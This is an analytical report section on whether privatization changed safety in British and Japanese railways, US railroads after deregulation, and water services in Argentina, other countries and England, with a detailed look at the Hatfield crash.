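Three accidents are too few to show that the long improvement has ended. Evans estimated a rate of 0.17 fatal train accidents a year for 2019, which implies about one between 2020 and October 2026. If the true rate had stayed at that level, the probability of three or more in that period would be about one in ten. The crashes do show that a clean record can be misleading. In 2019 the railway had gone twelve years without a fatal train accident, yet Evans estimated that one would happen about every six years.

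Most deaths on the railway have other causes, and these deaths also became much rarer over the long term. British Rail averaged 64 fatal personal accidents a year from 1967 to early 1994, and its successors averaged 23 over the next nine years. Excluding trespassers and suicides, accidents on the main lines killed 11 passengers or members of the public and one worker in the year to March 2025, according to *Rail safety* (2025) by the current safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. The definitions differ slightly from Evans's, but hardly enough to explain so large a fall.

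More recent reports are less encouraging. ORR's *Annual report health and safety Britain's railways 2025 2026* warns that deaths at level crossings have been rising and that planned protection for track workers sometimes fails, as in a fatal incident at Radlett. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) investigated a relatively high number of fatal accidents in 2025, according to its *Annual Report for 2025*. The government is now bringing train companies back into public ownership, so if accidents change over the next few years, researchers will again find it hard to tell whether the change in ownership was the cause.

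### Japan after 1987

Japan is a useful check on the British result because its reform did not generally separate the track from the trains. For the OECD report, Evans counted collisions, derailments and train fires on Japanese National Railways and its successors from 1971 to 2006, whether or not anyone was hurt. There were 806 in the 16 years before the 1987 reform and 331 in the 20 years after it. The state railway had already been reducing its accident rate by 5.0 percent a year (standard error 0.8 percentage points). If that trend had continued, there would have been roughly 450 accidents after the reform, rather than 331.

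Evans tested whether the reform had affected safety by fitting several versions of his model. A single downward trend of 6.5 percent a year fitted the whole period well. He then allowed the accident rate to jump up or down in 1987. The best estimate was a fall of 18 percent, with a standard error of 10 percent, but adding the jump did not significantly improve the fit. Letting the trend change as well did not significantly improve it either. He therefore found no reliable evidence that the reform had improved or harmed safety.

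"No significant change" is more informative for Japan than for Britain's fatal train accidents, because Japan's total includes hundreds of minor accidents. Two standard errors above the estimate is a rise of only about 2 percent. The true margin is wider, because the yearly numbers vary more than they would under the simplest model, but a large increase in the number of accidents still looks very unlikely.

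Evans repeated the analysis without Japan's high-speed Shinkansen lines and again estimated that the accident rate fell by 18 percent at the time of the reform. The Shinkansen lines almost never have accidents, and their share of train-kilometres rose from 5 percent in 1971 to 18 percent in 2006, which would have reduced the national accident rate even if the older lines had not improved.

The date of the reform is a problem here, as it was for Britain. The successor companies began operating in 1987, but the government owned all their shares for several more years and then sold them in stages. The largest passenger companies had private shareholders by the late 1990s, while some of the smaller companies remained state-owned. Evans therefore tests the effects of breaking up the national railway and managing it commercially more directly than the effects of private ownership.

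### The Amagasaki derailment

On 25 April 2005 a commuter train run by JR West, one of the successor companies, entered a curve near Amagasaki at about 116 km/h. The speed limit was 70 km/h. The train left the rails and hit an apartment building, killing the driver and 106 passengers. By then the government had sold all its shares in JR West.

Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission published its findings in 2007. The driver had overshot a station and was running more than a minute late. The commission concluded that he probably braked too late because he was listening to his conductor report the overshoot by radio and thinking about how to avoid punishment. JR West sent drivers who made mistakes on retraining courses that some of them regarded as a penalty, and he had already been through one. The commission said this way of managing drivers may have contributed to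 the accident.

The commission also criticized the timetable, which left drivers little time to recover from delays. It found that a newer automatic braking system would have prevented the derailment, but JR West had not yet installed it on that line.

The case for blaming commercial pressure is fairly strong. JR West competed with a private railway for commuters, and faster journeys helped it win them. Fear of punishment gives drivers a reason to speed when they are running late and to hide their mistakes. But this doesn't show that private ownership was to blame, because a state railway can also punish staff and run tight timetables. Evans counts nine fatal accidents in Britain since 1967 caused by excess speed or buffer overruns, all of them under British Rail.

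Comparing the worst disasters under each owner is inconclusive because the result depends on the starting year. The deadliest train accident on Japanese National Railways between 1971 and 1986 was a 1972 fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel that killed 30 people. Compared with that, Amagasaki seems to show that safety became much worse. But a comparison starting in 1960 would include two collisions on the state railway, in 1962 and 1963, that killed about 160 people each.

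Evans's analysis could not detect a change of this sort because it gives Amagasaki the same weight as a minor derailment. Amagasaki was one of nine train accidents in 2005, half as many as in 2004. Evans could not count deaths instead, because the Japanese figures combined the deaths of passengers and staff with those of trespassers. His result is good evidence that accidents did not become much more frequent, but it does not show whether JR West's management made a rare disaster more likely.

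### Did other railways improve as fast?

Accident rates fell at similar speeds in Britain, Japan and the European Union, according to Evans's 2013 review. If private ownership had a large effect on safety in either direction, the rates in Britain and Japan should have fallen much faster or slower than on railways that stayed mainly with the state. Fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 6.3 percent a year in the European Union between 1990 and 2009, when governments still owned most of the large passenger railways. They fell by 5.5 percent a year in Britain from 1967 to 2003, and a broader measure for Japan fell by 6.5 percent a year from 1971 to 2006.

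The periods and definitions differ, and the European total includes Britain, which accounted for about 12 percent of its train-kilometres. The British and European estimates also both have standard errors of more than one percentage point a year. The comparison therefore cannot rule out a modest effect of ownership, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from things public and private railways shared, such as new signalling and a better understanding of human error. Evans points out that railways often take many years to install a new safety device across a whole network, which would produce the sort of long, steady decline that all these countries had.

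### American railroads after economic deregulation

American railroads were already private, but they offer evidence on whether private owners take more risks when the government stops controlling their prices. Savage examined their record from 1960 to 2002. Safety was already getting worse in the 1960s, before deregulation. According to the OECD report, he attributes this to financial trouble. Railroads could not compete effectively under the old rules and cut their investment in track while introducing heavier freight cars. Together, these changes led to a sharp rise in derailments caused by broken rails.

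After the reforms of the 1970s and 1980, deaths fell among railroad staff, trespassers and road users at level crossings. Savage thinks that healthier finances allowed the railroads to invest more, while the Federal Railroad Administration's new standards and enforcement ensured that they did. The pattern of deaths fits this explanation, since better track and rolling stock protect staff, the people most often aboard American freight trains, but do little for trespassers, whose deaths fell the least.

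*The Determinants of Train Fatalities* (Clarke and Loeb, 2005) reached a similar conclusion using data from 1976 to 1992. Clarke and Loeb fitted separate models of deaths among trespassers, among level-crossing users, and among employees and passengers together. In all three groups, deaths after the Staggers Act of 1980, which gave railroads much more freedom to set prices, were lower than the other factors in the models predicted, and the differences tended to be statistically significant. Clarke and Loeb suspect that higher profits were the reason.

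Their study has only about five years of data from before the act, a short period for establishing what would have happened without it. The effects of stronger safety regulation, which began in 1970, may also have taken years to appear. The two studies are therefore good evidence against the fear that freedom to set prices would make railroads dangerous, but weaker evidence that it saved lives.

The 1960s are perhaps the more useful part of the American record, because they show that controlling a private company's prices does not necessarily protect the public. A railroad that earns too little to maintain its track may become more dangerous even if its owner and safety rules stay the same. Higher profits do not guarantee maintenance either, since the owners can keep the money, so Savage's explanation also includes enforcement.

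In the United States, the largest fall in deaths was among level-crossing users, and the federal government had been paying to make the crossings safer. Part of the improvement therefore did not depend on the railroads' profits.

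## What caused the Hatfield crash, and how much of it was privatization?

The Hatfield crash happened because a train ran at full speed over a rail that Railtrack and its maintenance contractor knew was in poor condition. Privatization did little to cause the cracks in the rail, but it contributed a good deal to the failure to replace the rail or slow the trains. Most of that effect came from the way the government divided British Rail into companies linked by contracts. There is weaker evidence that private ownership itself contributed.

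### The derailment

On 17 October 2000 an express from London King's Cross to Leeds was carrying 170 passengers and 12 staff, according to BBC News' *Hatfield* (2001). At about 12:23 it entered a long curve at Welham Green, just south of Hatfield, at about 115 mph, within the speed limit. The outer rail broke up under the train. The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the coaches behind them derailed, and the buffet car hit two of the structures that support the overhead wires. Four people in the buffet car died, and more than 70 people were injured.

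The driver was a trainee with a qualified supervisor beside her. She had passed no red signals, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the safety regulator that included the Railway Inspectorate, attributed the derailment to the rail. Its investigators pieced the fragments together and found that the first 35 metres of rail had broken into more than 300 pieces, the next 44 metres were intact, and a further 54 metres had also broken up. These measurements come from the North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a local history based largely on Adrian Gray's book about accidents on the line.

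### Why the rail shattered

A train wheel touches the rail over a patch about the size of a five pence coin. Repeated pressure and tearing forces in that patch can crack the steel, a process engineers call rolling contact fatigue. In one form, gauge corner cracking, the cracks appear on the upper inside edge of the rail, next to the wheel's flange. Investigators initially called the damage at Hatfield gauge corner cracking. Later research found most such cracks slightly nearer the middle of the rail, according to *Why Rails Crack?*, an Ingenia article by four rail engineers.

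The cracks begin at a shallow angle, but when they are about 30 millimetres long they tend to turn downwards, and the rail becomes much more likely to break. An ordinary break is fairly clean, but fatigue cracks lie close together, so the rail can shatter. According to Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, a shattered rail is more likely to derail a train because the wheels lose contact with it.

Ultrasonic inspection sends sound into the rail and measures the echoes from any defects. Closely spaced cracks near the surface can mask the echo from a deeper one, so a test might detect damage without showing how close the rail was to breaking. BreakingNews.ie quotes the HSE's finding that Railtrack's ultrasonic techniques did not seem to have been developed specifically for this kind of crack.

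In 2000, engineers knew about the cracks but did not fully understand them. British Rail's research centre had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s. A senior Railtrack engineer told The Independent (*Mystery source of deadly fractures that weaken tracks*) that the fatigue had started to appear over the previous decade, which would mean some years before privatization. Later research found that it could develop even when trains and track were well within safety standards. It was most likely on curves with a radius of about 1,500 metres, and the curve at Welham Green had a radius of 1,462 metres.

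### A defect known for 21 months

Accounts of when the railway discovered the defect differ by about a year. The prosecution at the later trial said it was 21 months before the crash, or about January 1999. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* gives 11 months. The World Socialist Web Site (2001), a partisan source reporting a leak to the *Financial Times*, says a draft of the industry's own inquiry dated the discovery to two years before the crash, when ultrasonic tests showed serious fatigue. The prosecution's date is the more precise of the two earlier ones. The 11-month figure probably refers to late 1999, when engineers began to treat this kind of cracking as an urgent problem on the whole line.

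A damaged rail in Durham alarmed Railtrack's engineers. In December 1999 a letter warned that Railtrack's own track specification did not guard well enough against this type of fatigue. The engineers reviewed the East Coast Main Line early in 2000 and listed the curves at Hatfield and Welham Green among their highest priorities.

They planned to replace the rail at Welham Green in May 2000, then moved the work forward to April because they considered it urgent. The new rail arrived on 28 April. But work at Hatfield overran, and the new rail lay beside the old one for almost six months. When the old rail broke, planners were suggesting dates as late as the start of 2001 for replacing it.

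The rail that broke was only five years old. Workers had installed it in 1995 to replace one that had lasted 13 years. Gray blames the fatigue partly on wheels that were no longer round, and on poor joints and poor packing under the rail.

Railtrack could still have slowed the trains while it waited for the rail to be replaced. *Recommendations by the Hatfield Investigation Board* (Health and Safety Commission, 2002), from the independent board that oversaw the HSE's investigation, says that the rail should have been replaced or a temporary speed restriction imposed. The failure to do either was the direct cause of the crash. The limits of ultrasonic testing matter less, because the engineers already knew enough to order a new rail.

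### What the companies and regulators did

Balfour Beatty's maintenance company inspected the track every week. Inspectors could see an approaching express only four seconds before it reached the curve, so they often looked at the rails from beside the track instead of standing on it. The Office of Rail Regulation's final report, published in 2006, found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively.

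The official investigation also found that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty effectively. The engineer Roger Kemp recounts in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* that Railtrack had left much of British Rail's engineering knowledge with its contractors. One manager involved in checking the contractors' work said he couldn't follow discussions of track work at Hitchin because they were too technical. Another, whose job description required excellent knowledge of railway engineering safety, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

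Railtrack also had no complete register of its track and other assets, according to Merkert's *The Restructuring and Future of the British Rail System* (2005). The investigation board recommended that Railtrack get access to basic information, such as the number of track defects, and keep it when a contractor changed. Without such information, Railtrack would have found it hard to decide which worn rails to replace first. The board also recommended that Railtrack specify who was responsible for imposing speed restrictions.

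The regulators knew about the wider problem of broken rails. After the number of breaks rose in the late 1990s, the Rail Regulator, who controlled Railtrack's charges, set new targets. But these targets were national, so they could not be used to decide whether trains should slow down on a particular curve.

*The UK Rail Industry 1993-2000* (Geoffrey Smith, 2002) criticizes the safety regulators for relying too heavily on Railtrack. This is plausible, since Railtrack approved the train companies' safety cases until 2000. The investigation board also wanted the HSE to assess the competence of everyone responsible for track maintenance when reviewing Railtrack's own safety case.

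### How much of the failure came from privatization

The main failures had different causes, and a state railway could have made several of the same mistakes:

| What went wrong | Main cause | Could it have happened on a state railway? |
|---|---|---|
| Cracks formed in a rail only five years old | Poorly understood wear | Yes |
| Tests could not reliably show how deep the cracks were | Limits of ultrasonic inspection | Yes |
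| Railtrack did not correct the contractor's poor work | Contracting and lost engineering knowledge | Less likely, if the railway kept its own engineers |
| The new rail lay unused for almost six months | Poor planning and an overrunning job | Yes |
| Trains kept running at full speed | Penalties for delay and a misjudged risk | Yes, but with less financial pressure |

Private ownership isn't the main cause of any of these failures. Railtrack had already bought the new rail and had it delivered, which doesn't fit the usual fear that a private owner will refuse to pay for maintenance. Merkert does say its managers concentrated on shareholders instead of the daily running of the railway. He also says the government had appointed most of the top managers from outside the industry, so their inexperience was partly the government's choice.

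The penalties for delay probably mattered more. Railtrack had to compensate train companies when its performance fell below an agreed level, and speed limits make trains late. Gray, summarizing the final report, writes that Railtrack's decisions were biased towards performance and that there was a "marked reluctance to impose speed limits".

The penalties seem to have improved punctuality, as intended. Andrew Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, combined punctuality and cancellations in one measure, which rose from 87.7 percent in the 1990s before the sale to 91.0 percent between the sale and Hatfield. He attributes much of the improvement to a fall in the delays that Railtrack caused. The same penalties would have discouraged Railtrack from imposing a precautionary speed limit.

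This reverses the argument that fear of lost revenue makes an owner careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing trains at Welham Green for six months would have cost Railtrack £1 million in compensation, and that managers expected a crash to cost the company £20 million. A speed limit would then have saved Railtrack money only if it reduced the chance of a crash by at least 1 in 20. In fact, Railtrack had to pay train companies more than £500 million in compensation for the disruption after Hatfield. With a crash that expensive, a reduction of 1 in 500 would have been enough to justify the speed limit. So even a company that cared only about profit had a good reason to slow the trains, provided it understood the danger.

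The penalties were part of the contracts between the track owner and the train companies. A government could impose similar penalties on a state-owned track company, although managers who don't answer to shareholders might respond less strongly. An integrated railway would not pay itself compensation, but late trains would still lose it passengers and draw complaints from politicians.

The loss of engineering knowledge is the best evidence against the reform. British Rail employed its own maintenance staff, and all its departments could consult the same research centre. The government turned the maintenance units into separate companies and sold them, and at one point more than 2,000 subcontractors worked on the track. Railtrack therefore depended on its contractors for the knowledge it needed to supervise them.

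Kemp goes further and places much of the blame on how privatization divided responsibility for the system. The cracks depended on wheel shape, train suspension, traffic speed and track condition. After privatization, different companies controlled these, and no single organization below the government was responsible for how they worked together. Stiff suspension keeps a fast train stable on straight track but increases the forces on the rails in curves. Contractual relationships made it harder for engineers to agree on a compromise in cases like this.

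However, Kemp admits that British Rail had never managed this problem particularly well. When it bought the trains that ran on this line, it did not ask the designers to consider rolling contact fatigue, even though its own research centre had studied it, so keeping knowledge in one organization doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Kemp also points out that airlines are very safe despite depending on separate companies for aircraft, airports and air traffic control. On Kemp's evidence, the danger came from how the government separated the companies and from the knowledge Railtrack lost in the process.

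State railways also had accidents caused by broken rails. A broken rail led to the 1967 Hither Green derailment, and in 1980 an express derailed at 96 mph at a broken weld near Bushey (inspector's report to the Department of Transport, 1980). These accidents show that British Rail could suffer a similar failure, but they are weaker evidence that it would have left a rail in place for months after its engineers had said replacing it was urgent. Public ownership does not guarantee good inspection either, since Network Rail missed an inspection before the 2007 Grayrigg derailment, according to SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment*.

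A state owner that is short of money can also let a maintenance backlog build up. Sir Christopher Foster, one of the architects of the rail reform, argues that British Rail cut maintenance substantially in 1992 under pressure from the Treasury and kept it low for two years. He thinks this could have contributed to Hatfield, but the connection is speculative because the rail that broke dated from 1995, and Foster has an interest in defending the reform.

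### Broken rails before and after 1994

If privatization had made track maintenance worse in general, broken rails should have become more common. Andrew Smith, whose doctoral research Network Rail funded, compiled the figures from 1969 to 2002. Britain had about 740 broken rails a year on average. He also calculated the number per train-kilometre, setting 1969 at 100:

| Period | Broken rails per train-kilometre |
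|---|---|
| 1970s | 118.4 |
| 1980s | 116.5 |
| 1990s, before the sale of Railtrack | 102.4 |
| After the sale, before Hatfield | 116.7 |
| After Hatfield, to 2001/02 | 79.5 |

The rate of broken rails rose by 14 percent after the sale, with a considerable increase in 1998/99 and 1999/2000. This is some evidence that the track was getting worse. Traffic growth does not easily explain the increase, because the rate already allows for the distance that trains ran. However, the rise only returned the rate to its level under British Rail in the 1970s and 1980s, and Smith says that it had begun to fall again before Hatfield.

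Private ownership is one of several possible explanations. Britain had replaced a lot of track in the 1970s, and much of it was due for replacement again. The government had created Railtrack without giving it extra money for this work, and British Rail's earlier cuts could also have had a delayed effect. The comparison uses only about four years of data after the sale, which is too little to separate these causes.

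The number of broken rails is also a weak measure of danger because a clean break counts the same as a rail that shatters under a train, which is far more likely to cause a derailment. Few serious accidents in Britain have begun with a broken rail, and the national accident record kept improving while the number of breaks was rising.

### The speed limits and the end of Railtrack

Two days after the crash, Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on main lines, Railway Gazette reported. Railtrack then inspected the network for similar cracks and found so many that it slowed trains and replaced rails across the country. Passenger numbers fell by as much as 40 percent at first. Smith's measure of punctuality and cancellations dropped from 91.0 to 81.5 percent, and RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield* says the industry needed more than two years of rail replacement to return to normal.

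The disruption badly damaged Railtrack's finances, but the company had other serious problems. Its estimate of the cost of upgrading the West Coast Main Line had risen from £2.3 billion in 1996 to £5.8 billion in 2000. Railtrack asked the government for help but considered the £1.5 billion it offered insufficient. In October 2001 the government withdrew its support and put Railtrack into administration, a legal procedure in which outside accountants run an insolvent company. Tom Winsor, then the Rail Regulator, maintains that he could have rescued Railtrack by reviewing the charges it received from train companies, but that neither Railtrack nor the government asked him to until the last minute.

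Network Rail, which reinvests any profit it makes, bought Railtrack in October 2002 and soon began to bring maintenance back in-house. Kemp reports that Network Rail replaced and ground more rail than either Railtrack or British Rail had, helped by a large increase in subsidy. Grinding removes a thin layer of steel and restores the rail's shape, which helps control the cracks. If British Rail also did too little of this, the comparison counts against the old state railway as well as Railtrack.

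### The trials

In 2003 prosecutors charged five managers and two companies, Network Rail (as Railtrack's successor) and Balfour Beatty's maintenance division, with manslaughter and safety offences. The trial began in January 2005. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against the managers, and the trade magazine Building reports that Balfour Beatty was also cleared of corporate manslaughter. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to the safety charges in July, and the jury found Network Rail guilty of breaking safety law in September.

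The court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million, and Network Rail £3.5 million. Network Rail had replaced Railtrack, so its fine did not punish Railtrack's former shareholders. The fine was also less than 1 percent of the compensation Railtrack had owed the train companies. If companies in Railtrack's position fear the cost of an accident, they are likely to fear the disruption much more than the fine.

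### Was the response excessive?

Andrew Smith argues that it was. The railway's annual costs rose by £2.9 billion after inflation, or 47 percent, between 1999/2000 and 2001/02. He estimates that £2.1 billion of this was an effect of Hatfield and not of other factors such as traffic growth. Over the same period, passenger deaths fell from an average of 28 a year in the decade before Hatfield to 15.5 in the two years from April 2000, which include the crash itself. The industry valued preventing one death at £3.35 million, so he puts the yearly benefit at

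*(28 − 15.5) × £3.35 million ≈ £42 million*

Even preventing every passenger death would have been worth only £94 million a year by this method. Smith concludes that the extra spending was very poor value if safety was the main reason for it, and that the money would have done more good on the roads or in the health service.

The comparison probably exaggerates the waste. The £2.1 billion includes everything that became more expensive after Hatfield, and train operators, who do not maintain the track, accounted for 42 percent of the total rise in costs. Merkert adds that contractors could raise their prices because there were too few of them to do all the work. The estimated benefit also leaves out injuries, staff deaths and the value of avoiding another long disruption. But even if only a tenth of the £2.1 billion went on safety, that would still be five times the estimated benefit. Slower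 and less reliable trains can also cause deaths by leading passengers to travel by road instead.

A minister told Parliament in January 2001 that the HSE had assessed Railtrack's remedial measures and was satisfied with them (Hansard). Railtrack had just learned that a rail could shatter under a train, and it did not know which other rails were close to shattering, so slowing trains widely was a reasonable precaution, even if years of heavy spending were not.

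An article in Ingenia compared standard maintenance with a programme designed to prevent these cracks. The programme cost more at first but eventually saved money at most of the sites studied, including £166,000 over 20 years at one site. Using it selectively requires reliable records of the track. In 2002 the investigation board recommended that Railtrack build a database showing the condition of every rail on the network, with a deadline for repairing each badly worn section.

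## Did water, gas and electricity become less safe in private hands?

Tap water became safer in England and Wales after the government sold the water industry, and in Argentina fewer young children died where private companies took over the supply. But English water companies still release a great deal of sewage into rivers, and serious pollution rose sharply in 2024. There is no good evidence that the sale of the British gas and electricity companies led to more injuries, but few researchers have looked. In Victoria, Australia, privately run power lines started some of the fires that killed 173 people in February 2009, though most of the evidence points to the age of the lines and how they were regulated.

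### Child deaths in Argentina

Unclean water gives young children diarrhoea and other infections, which in poor districts kill often enough for a change to show up in death records within a few years. Researchers who study water therefore avoid the main difficulty of studying railways, where fatal crashes are too rare to show whether safety has changed.

The best-known study is *Water for Life* (2005), by the economists Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Ernesto Schargrodsky. During the 1990s, private companies took over water services in about 30 percent of Argentina's municipalities, home to about 60 percent of its people. The largest contract covered Buenos Aires and its suburbs, where the French company Lyonnaise des Eaux and its partners began work in 1993. Under a 30-year concession, they ran the system and kept the profits while the state still owned the pipes.

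Galiani and colleagues compared these municipalities with others where public bodies or non-profit cooperatives still supplied the water. Child mortality followed a similar path in both groups until the mid-1990s, then fell faster where companies had taken over. The extra fall was about 8 percent after dropping municipalities that had no close counterpart in the other group, and nearer 5 percent with all of them included. About six in every 1,000 children under five died each year at the start of the decade, so an extra fall of 8 percent means roughly one fewer death a year for every 2,000 children. In the poorest municipalities the extra fall was 26 percent.

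Provinces that brought in private companies might also have improved their hospitals or recovered faster from recession. Galiani and colleagues tested this by looking at causes of death. Deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases fell significantly more where companies had taken over, but deaths from causes unrelated to water did not. Better hospitals or higher incomes should have reduced some of those deaths too. They found that neither economic shocks nor earlier changes in child mortality predicted which municipalities would privatize. This evidence is about as strong as a study of privatization can provide without assigning owners at random.

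Private companies could have saved children by bringing piped water to more homes or by improving service in homes that already had it. In Buenos Aires, they extended the network mostly into poorer suburbs, because richer districts already had pipes. They also repaired faults faster, raised water pressure and ended summer shortages. Galiani and colleagues could not cleanly separate how much new connections and better service each contributed to the fall in deaths, but the large effect in the poorest municipalities suggests that new connections mattered a good deal.

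The companies extended the network partly because their contract required it. At first, new customers had to pay a connection charge that many poor families could not afford, but a renegotiation in 1997 shifted much of the cost onto everyone's bills. The study measures the combined effect of all these changes, including new money, new managers and binding targets. A public company with the same money and targets might have done as well.

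### Do studies elsewhere agree?

The evidence from other countries is mixed. *The child health implications of privatizing Africa's urban water supply* (Kosec, 2014) uses data on children in 39 African countries from 1986 to 2010. When private companies became involved in piped water, the share of urban children under five with diarrhoea fell by 2.6 percentage points, or 16 percent of its average level. Children in the poorest households benefited most. The share of people using piped water rose by 9.7 percentage points, which could explain the improvement. Most of these arrangements were leases or management contracts, so the results are evidence about private operation more than private ownership.

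Cities that hire a private operator may differ from other cities in many ways. Kosec therefore used changes in the share of the world's private water business held by companies from each country's former colonial power. When French companies were growing, for example, former French colonies became more likely to hire a private operator, for reasons that had little to do with the health of local children. She found no effect on respiratory illness or on rural children, whom the urban reforms should not have helped.

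The size of the effect is less certain. In an earlier discussion paper with the same title, countries and years, Kosec (2013) estimated a fall of 5.6 points, or 35 percent. Changes to the analysis therefore cut the estimate by more than half, though both versions found a fall.

Brazilian results have become less favourable over time. *A privatização beneficia os pobres* ("Does privatization benefit the poor?") compared municipalities in the states of Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo and found that child mortality fell significantly after privatization. As in Argentina, only deaths from infectious and parasitic diseases were affected. The improvement seemed to come from better service rather than wider access. *Private ownership of water and wastewater systems* (Chaves, 2025) later extended an earlier national study to cover 1998 to 2021. It found that some municipalities had less sanitation-related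 disease after privatization, while others had the same amount or more.

Chaves also used a newer method, which compares municipalities that change owners only with those that have not yet switched or never do. When municipalities switch in different years, an ordinary difference-in-differences calculation may also compare them with those that switched earlier. That comparison is misleading if the benefits of a switch build up slowly, because the earlier group is still improving. The newer method was not available before about 2020, so some estimates from earlier studies may need revision.

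Barrera-Osorio, Olivera and Ospino (2012), in *Does Society Win or Lose as a Result of Privatization*, found that privatization improved water quality in Colombia. Granados and Sanchez Torres (2014), in *Water Reforms, Decentralization and Child Mortality in Colombia, 1990–2005*, found that child mortality fell more slowly in municipalities that had reformed their water services. The reform they studied, a 1994 law, moved these services from municipal departments to specialized companies, which a municipality could own itself, so their finding is a reason for caution about reorganization more than about private ownership.

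Uruguay let private companies run some of its water services in the 1990s, then took the services back after a referendum in 2004. Borraz, González-Pampillón and Olarreaga (2013), in *Water Nationalization and Service Quality*, found that privatization had done little for access to sewers, while nationalization improved both access for the poorest households and water quality. So the gains in Argentina do not show that private operators are better in general. Uruguay's public water company was already fairly capable, which left private companies less to improve and made it better able to replace them.

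### Drinking water in England and Wales

Almost every home in England and Wales already had piped water, so the 1989 sale could affect health only through the quality and price of the supply. Private companies that had never been nationalized already served about a quarter of the population.

The public water authorities had fallen behind on the work. Governments had restricted the authorities' borrowing since the 1970s, and much of the country's coastal sewage went into the sea with little treatment. Gopal (2026) recounts in *Renationalising the water industry* that the government cleared the companies' debts at the sale and gave them extra cash, and that the companies have since invested more than £236 billion. European directives required much of this spending, and customers ultimately pay for it.

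Drinking water improved after privatization. When the Drinking Water Inspectorate began work in 1990, roughly one or two in every hundred tests failed to meet the legal standards. By the mid-2000s fewer than one in a thousand failed, and the rate has remained very low. This is good evidence that private companies can supply safe water under a specialist inspector, but weaker evidence that private ownership improved the water, because the new inspectorate, standards and investment arrived at about the same time.

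Publicly owned Scottish Water is a useful comparison because Scotland applies similar standards. The utility now passes about 99.9 percent of its tests too, although it reached that level some years later. Scotland has many small rural supplies, which are harder to treat, so public ownership did not necessarily cause the delay. Tap water is now almost equally safe under the two systems.

Serious failures have happened under both public and private ownership, even in the same region. In July 1988 a driver tipped 20 tonnes of aluminium sulphate into the wrong tank at a treatment works near Camelford in Cornwall. The works supplied about 20,000 people, and the state-owned South West Water Authority took more than two weeks to tell the public what had happened. In May 2024 its private successor, South West Water, supplied water containing the parasite cryptosporidium to Brixham in Devon. More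 than 100 people had confirmed infections, and about 17,000 households had to boil their water.

Some companies have also been slow to correct known faults. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Chief Inspector’s Annual Report 2025 England* (2026) introduces a measure of how well companies carry out the work that the inspectorate legally requires. South East Water, Southern Water, South West Water and Anglian Water were outliers. This measure may give an earlier warning than the pass rate, because a company can pass almost all its tests while falling behind on work meant to prevent future failures.

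The water companies' incentive to collect bills could also have harmed health. In the early 1990s they cut off households that did not pay, with about 21,000 disconnections in 1991–92. Doctors worried that this would spread dysentery, which was increasing at the time, but nobody established that disconnections caused the increase. In 1999 Parliament banned disconnecting homes from the water supply for non-payment, which removed the danger while leaving the companies in private hands.

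### Sewage in rivers

River pollution mainly endangers wildlife and people who swim or row, since companies treat river water before they supply it. Many British sewers carry both sewage and rainwater. Heavy rain can fill them, and overflows then release the mixture into rivers so that it does not back up into homes. Companies may legally use these overflows in exceptional conditions, but companies also pollute by failing to maintain pumps, pipes and treatment works.

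Treated sewage has become much cleaner since the sale. Between 1995 and 2020, treatment works in England cut the phosphorus they put into rivers by about two-thirds and the ammonia, which kills fish, by about four-fifths. Companies achieved this mostly by installing treatment equipment that the law required.

The Environment Agency's *Water and sewerage companies in England* rates the nine large companies on pollution and other measures. LBC reports that they earned 19 of a possible 36 stars for 2024, down from 25 the year before and the lowest total since the ratings began in 2011. Severn Trent had four stars, Thames Water had one and the other seven had two each. The agency has made its criteria stricter over the years, which may explain part of the low total.

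But stricter marking does not explain the rise in serious pollution. According to the Consumer Council for Water, serious incidents increased by 60 percent in 2024, and Thames Water, Southern Water and Yorkshire Water caused 81 percent of them. Thames alone had 33 of the 75 incidents, more than twice its number for 2023, so it accounts for most of the increase. Weather can partly explain one bad year, but the Environment Agency had expected serious incidents to be approaching zero by 2025.

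Private ownership alone cannot explain these differences, because Severn Trent and Thames are both private, with the same regulators and the same system of price control, yet they received the best and worst ratings. Stock-market listing doesn't explain them either. Severn Trent, United Utilities and South West Water's parent company are all listed, but United Utilities and South West Water had only two stars. In *NRW strengthens regulation of water companies as annual performance reports published*, Natural Resources Wales praises the small private company Hafren Dyfrdwy for its clean record on serious pollution, while the much larger Welsh Water, which has no shareholders, has done poorly in recent years.

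Comparing the rivers of England and Scotland is much harder. About two-thirds of Scotland's water bodies are in good condition, compared with about one-sixth of England's, but Scotland has far fewer people per square kilometre and less intensive farming. Sewage spill data can't settle the comparison either, because every storm overflow in England has had a monitor since the end of 2023, while Scottish Water monitored only a small fraction of its overflows until recently. English monitors recorded about 3.6 million hours of spills in 2024, but nobody knows whether that is more or less than in 1989, because there were so few monitors before the late 2010s.

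English counts of pollution incidents will soon become harder to compare over time as well. Under new guidance, the Environment Agency has changed how it records incidents from the start of 2026. It warns in *Revamped ratings to drive better water company performance* that the number of incidents will appear to rise as a result. The agency will also replace its star ratings in 2027. Anyone who later judges the effect of a change of ownership in these years will have to allow for both changes.

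Enforcement has also been weak at times. Since about 2010, companies have taken many of the official samples from their own sewage works, and the government cut the agency's funding for environmental protection heavily over the following decade. Southern Water employees hid the poor performance of some works by arranging for them to have no flow when samples were due. In 2021 a court fined the company £90 million for thousands of illegal discharges between 2010 and 2015.

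That was an exceptional penalty. The Environment Agency has concluded 67 prosecutions of water and sewerage companies since 2015, with fines totalling just over £153 million. Excluding the Southern Water case, the average fine is about £1 million, which is small for an industry that spends billions of pounds a year. A company that expected fines of that size, and thought it might escape them, could save money by putting off repairs.

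Leakage wastes water but seldom threatens health. It fell quickly under both private and public ownership once a regulator insisted. Leakage from the privatized companies rose in the first years after the sale and peaked in the mid-1990s. After the drought of 1995, the government pressed for binding targets, and the companies cut leakage by about a third within a few years. It then changed little for much of the next two decades. Scottish Water, which is publicly owned, more than halved its leakage after 2005, although it still loses more water per property than the average English company.

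### Thames Water and the effects of debt

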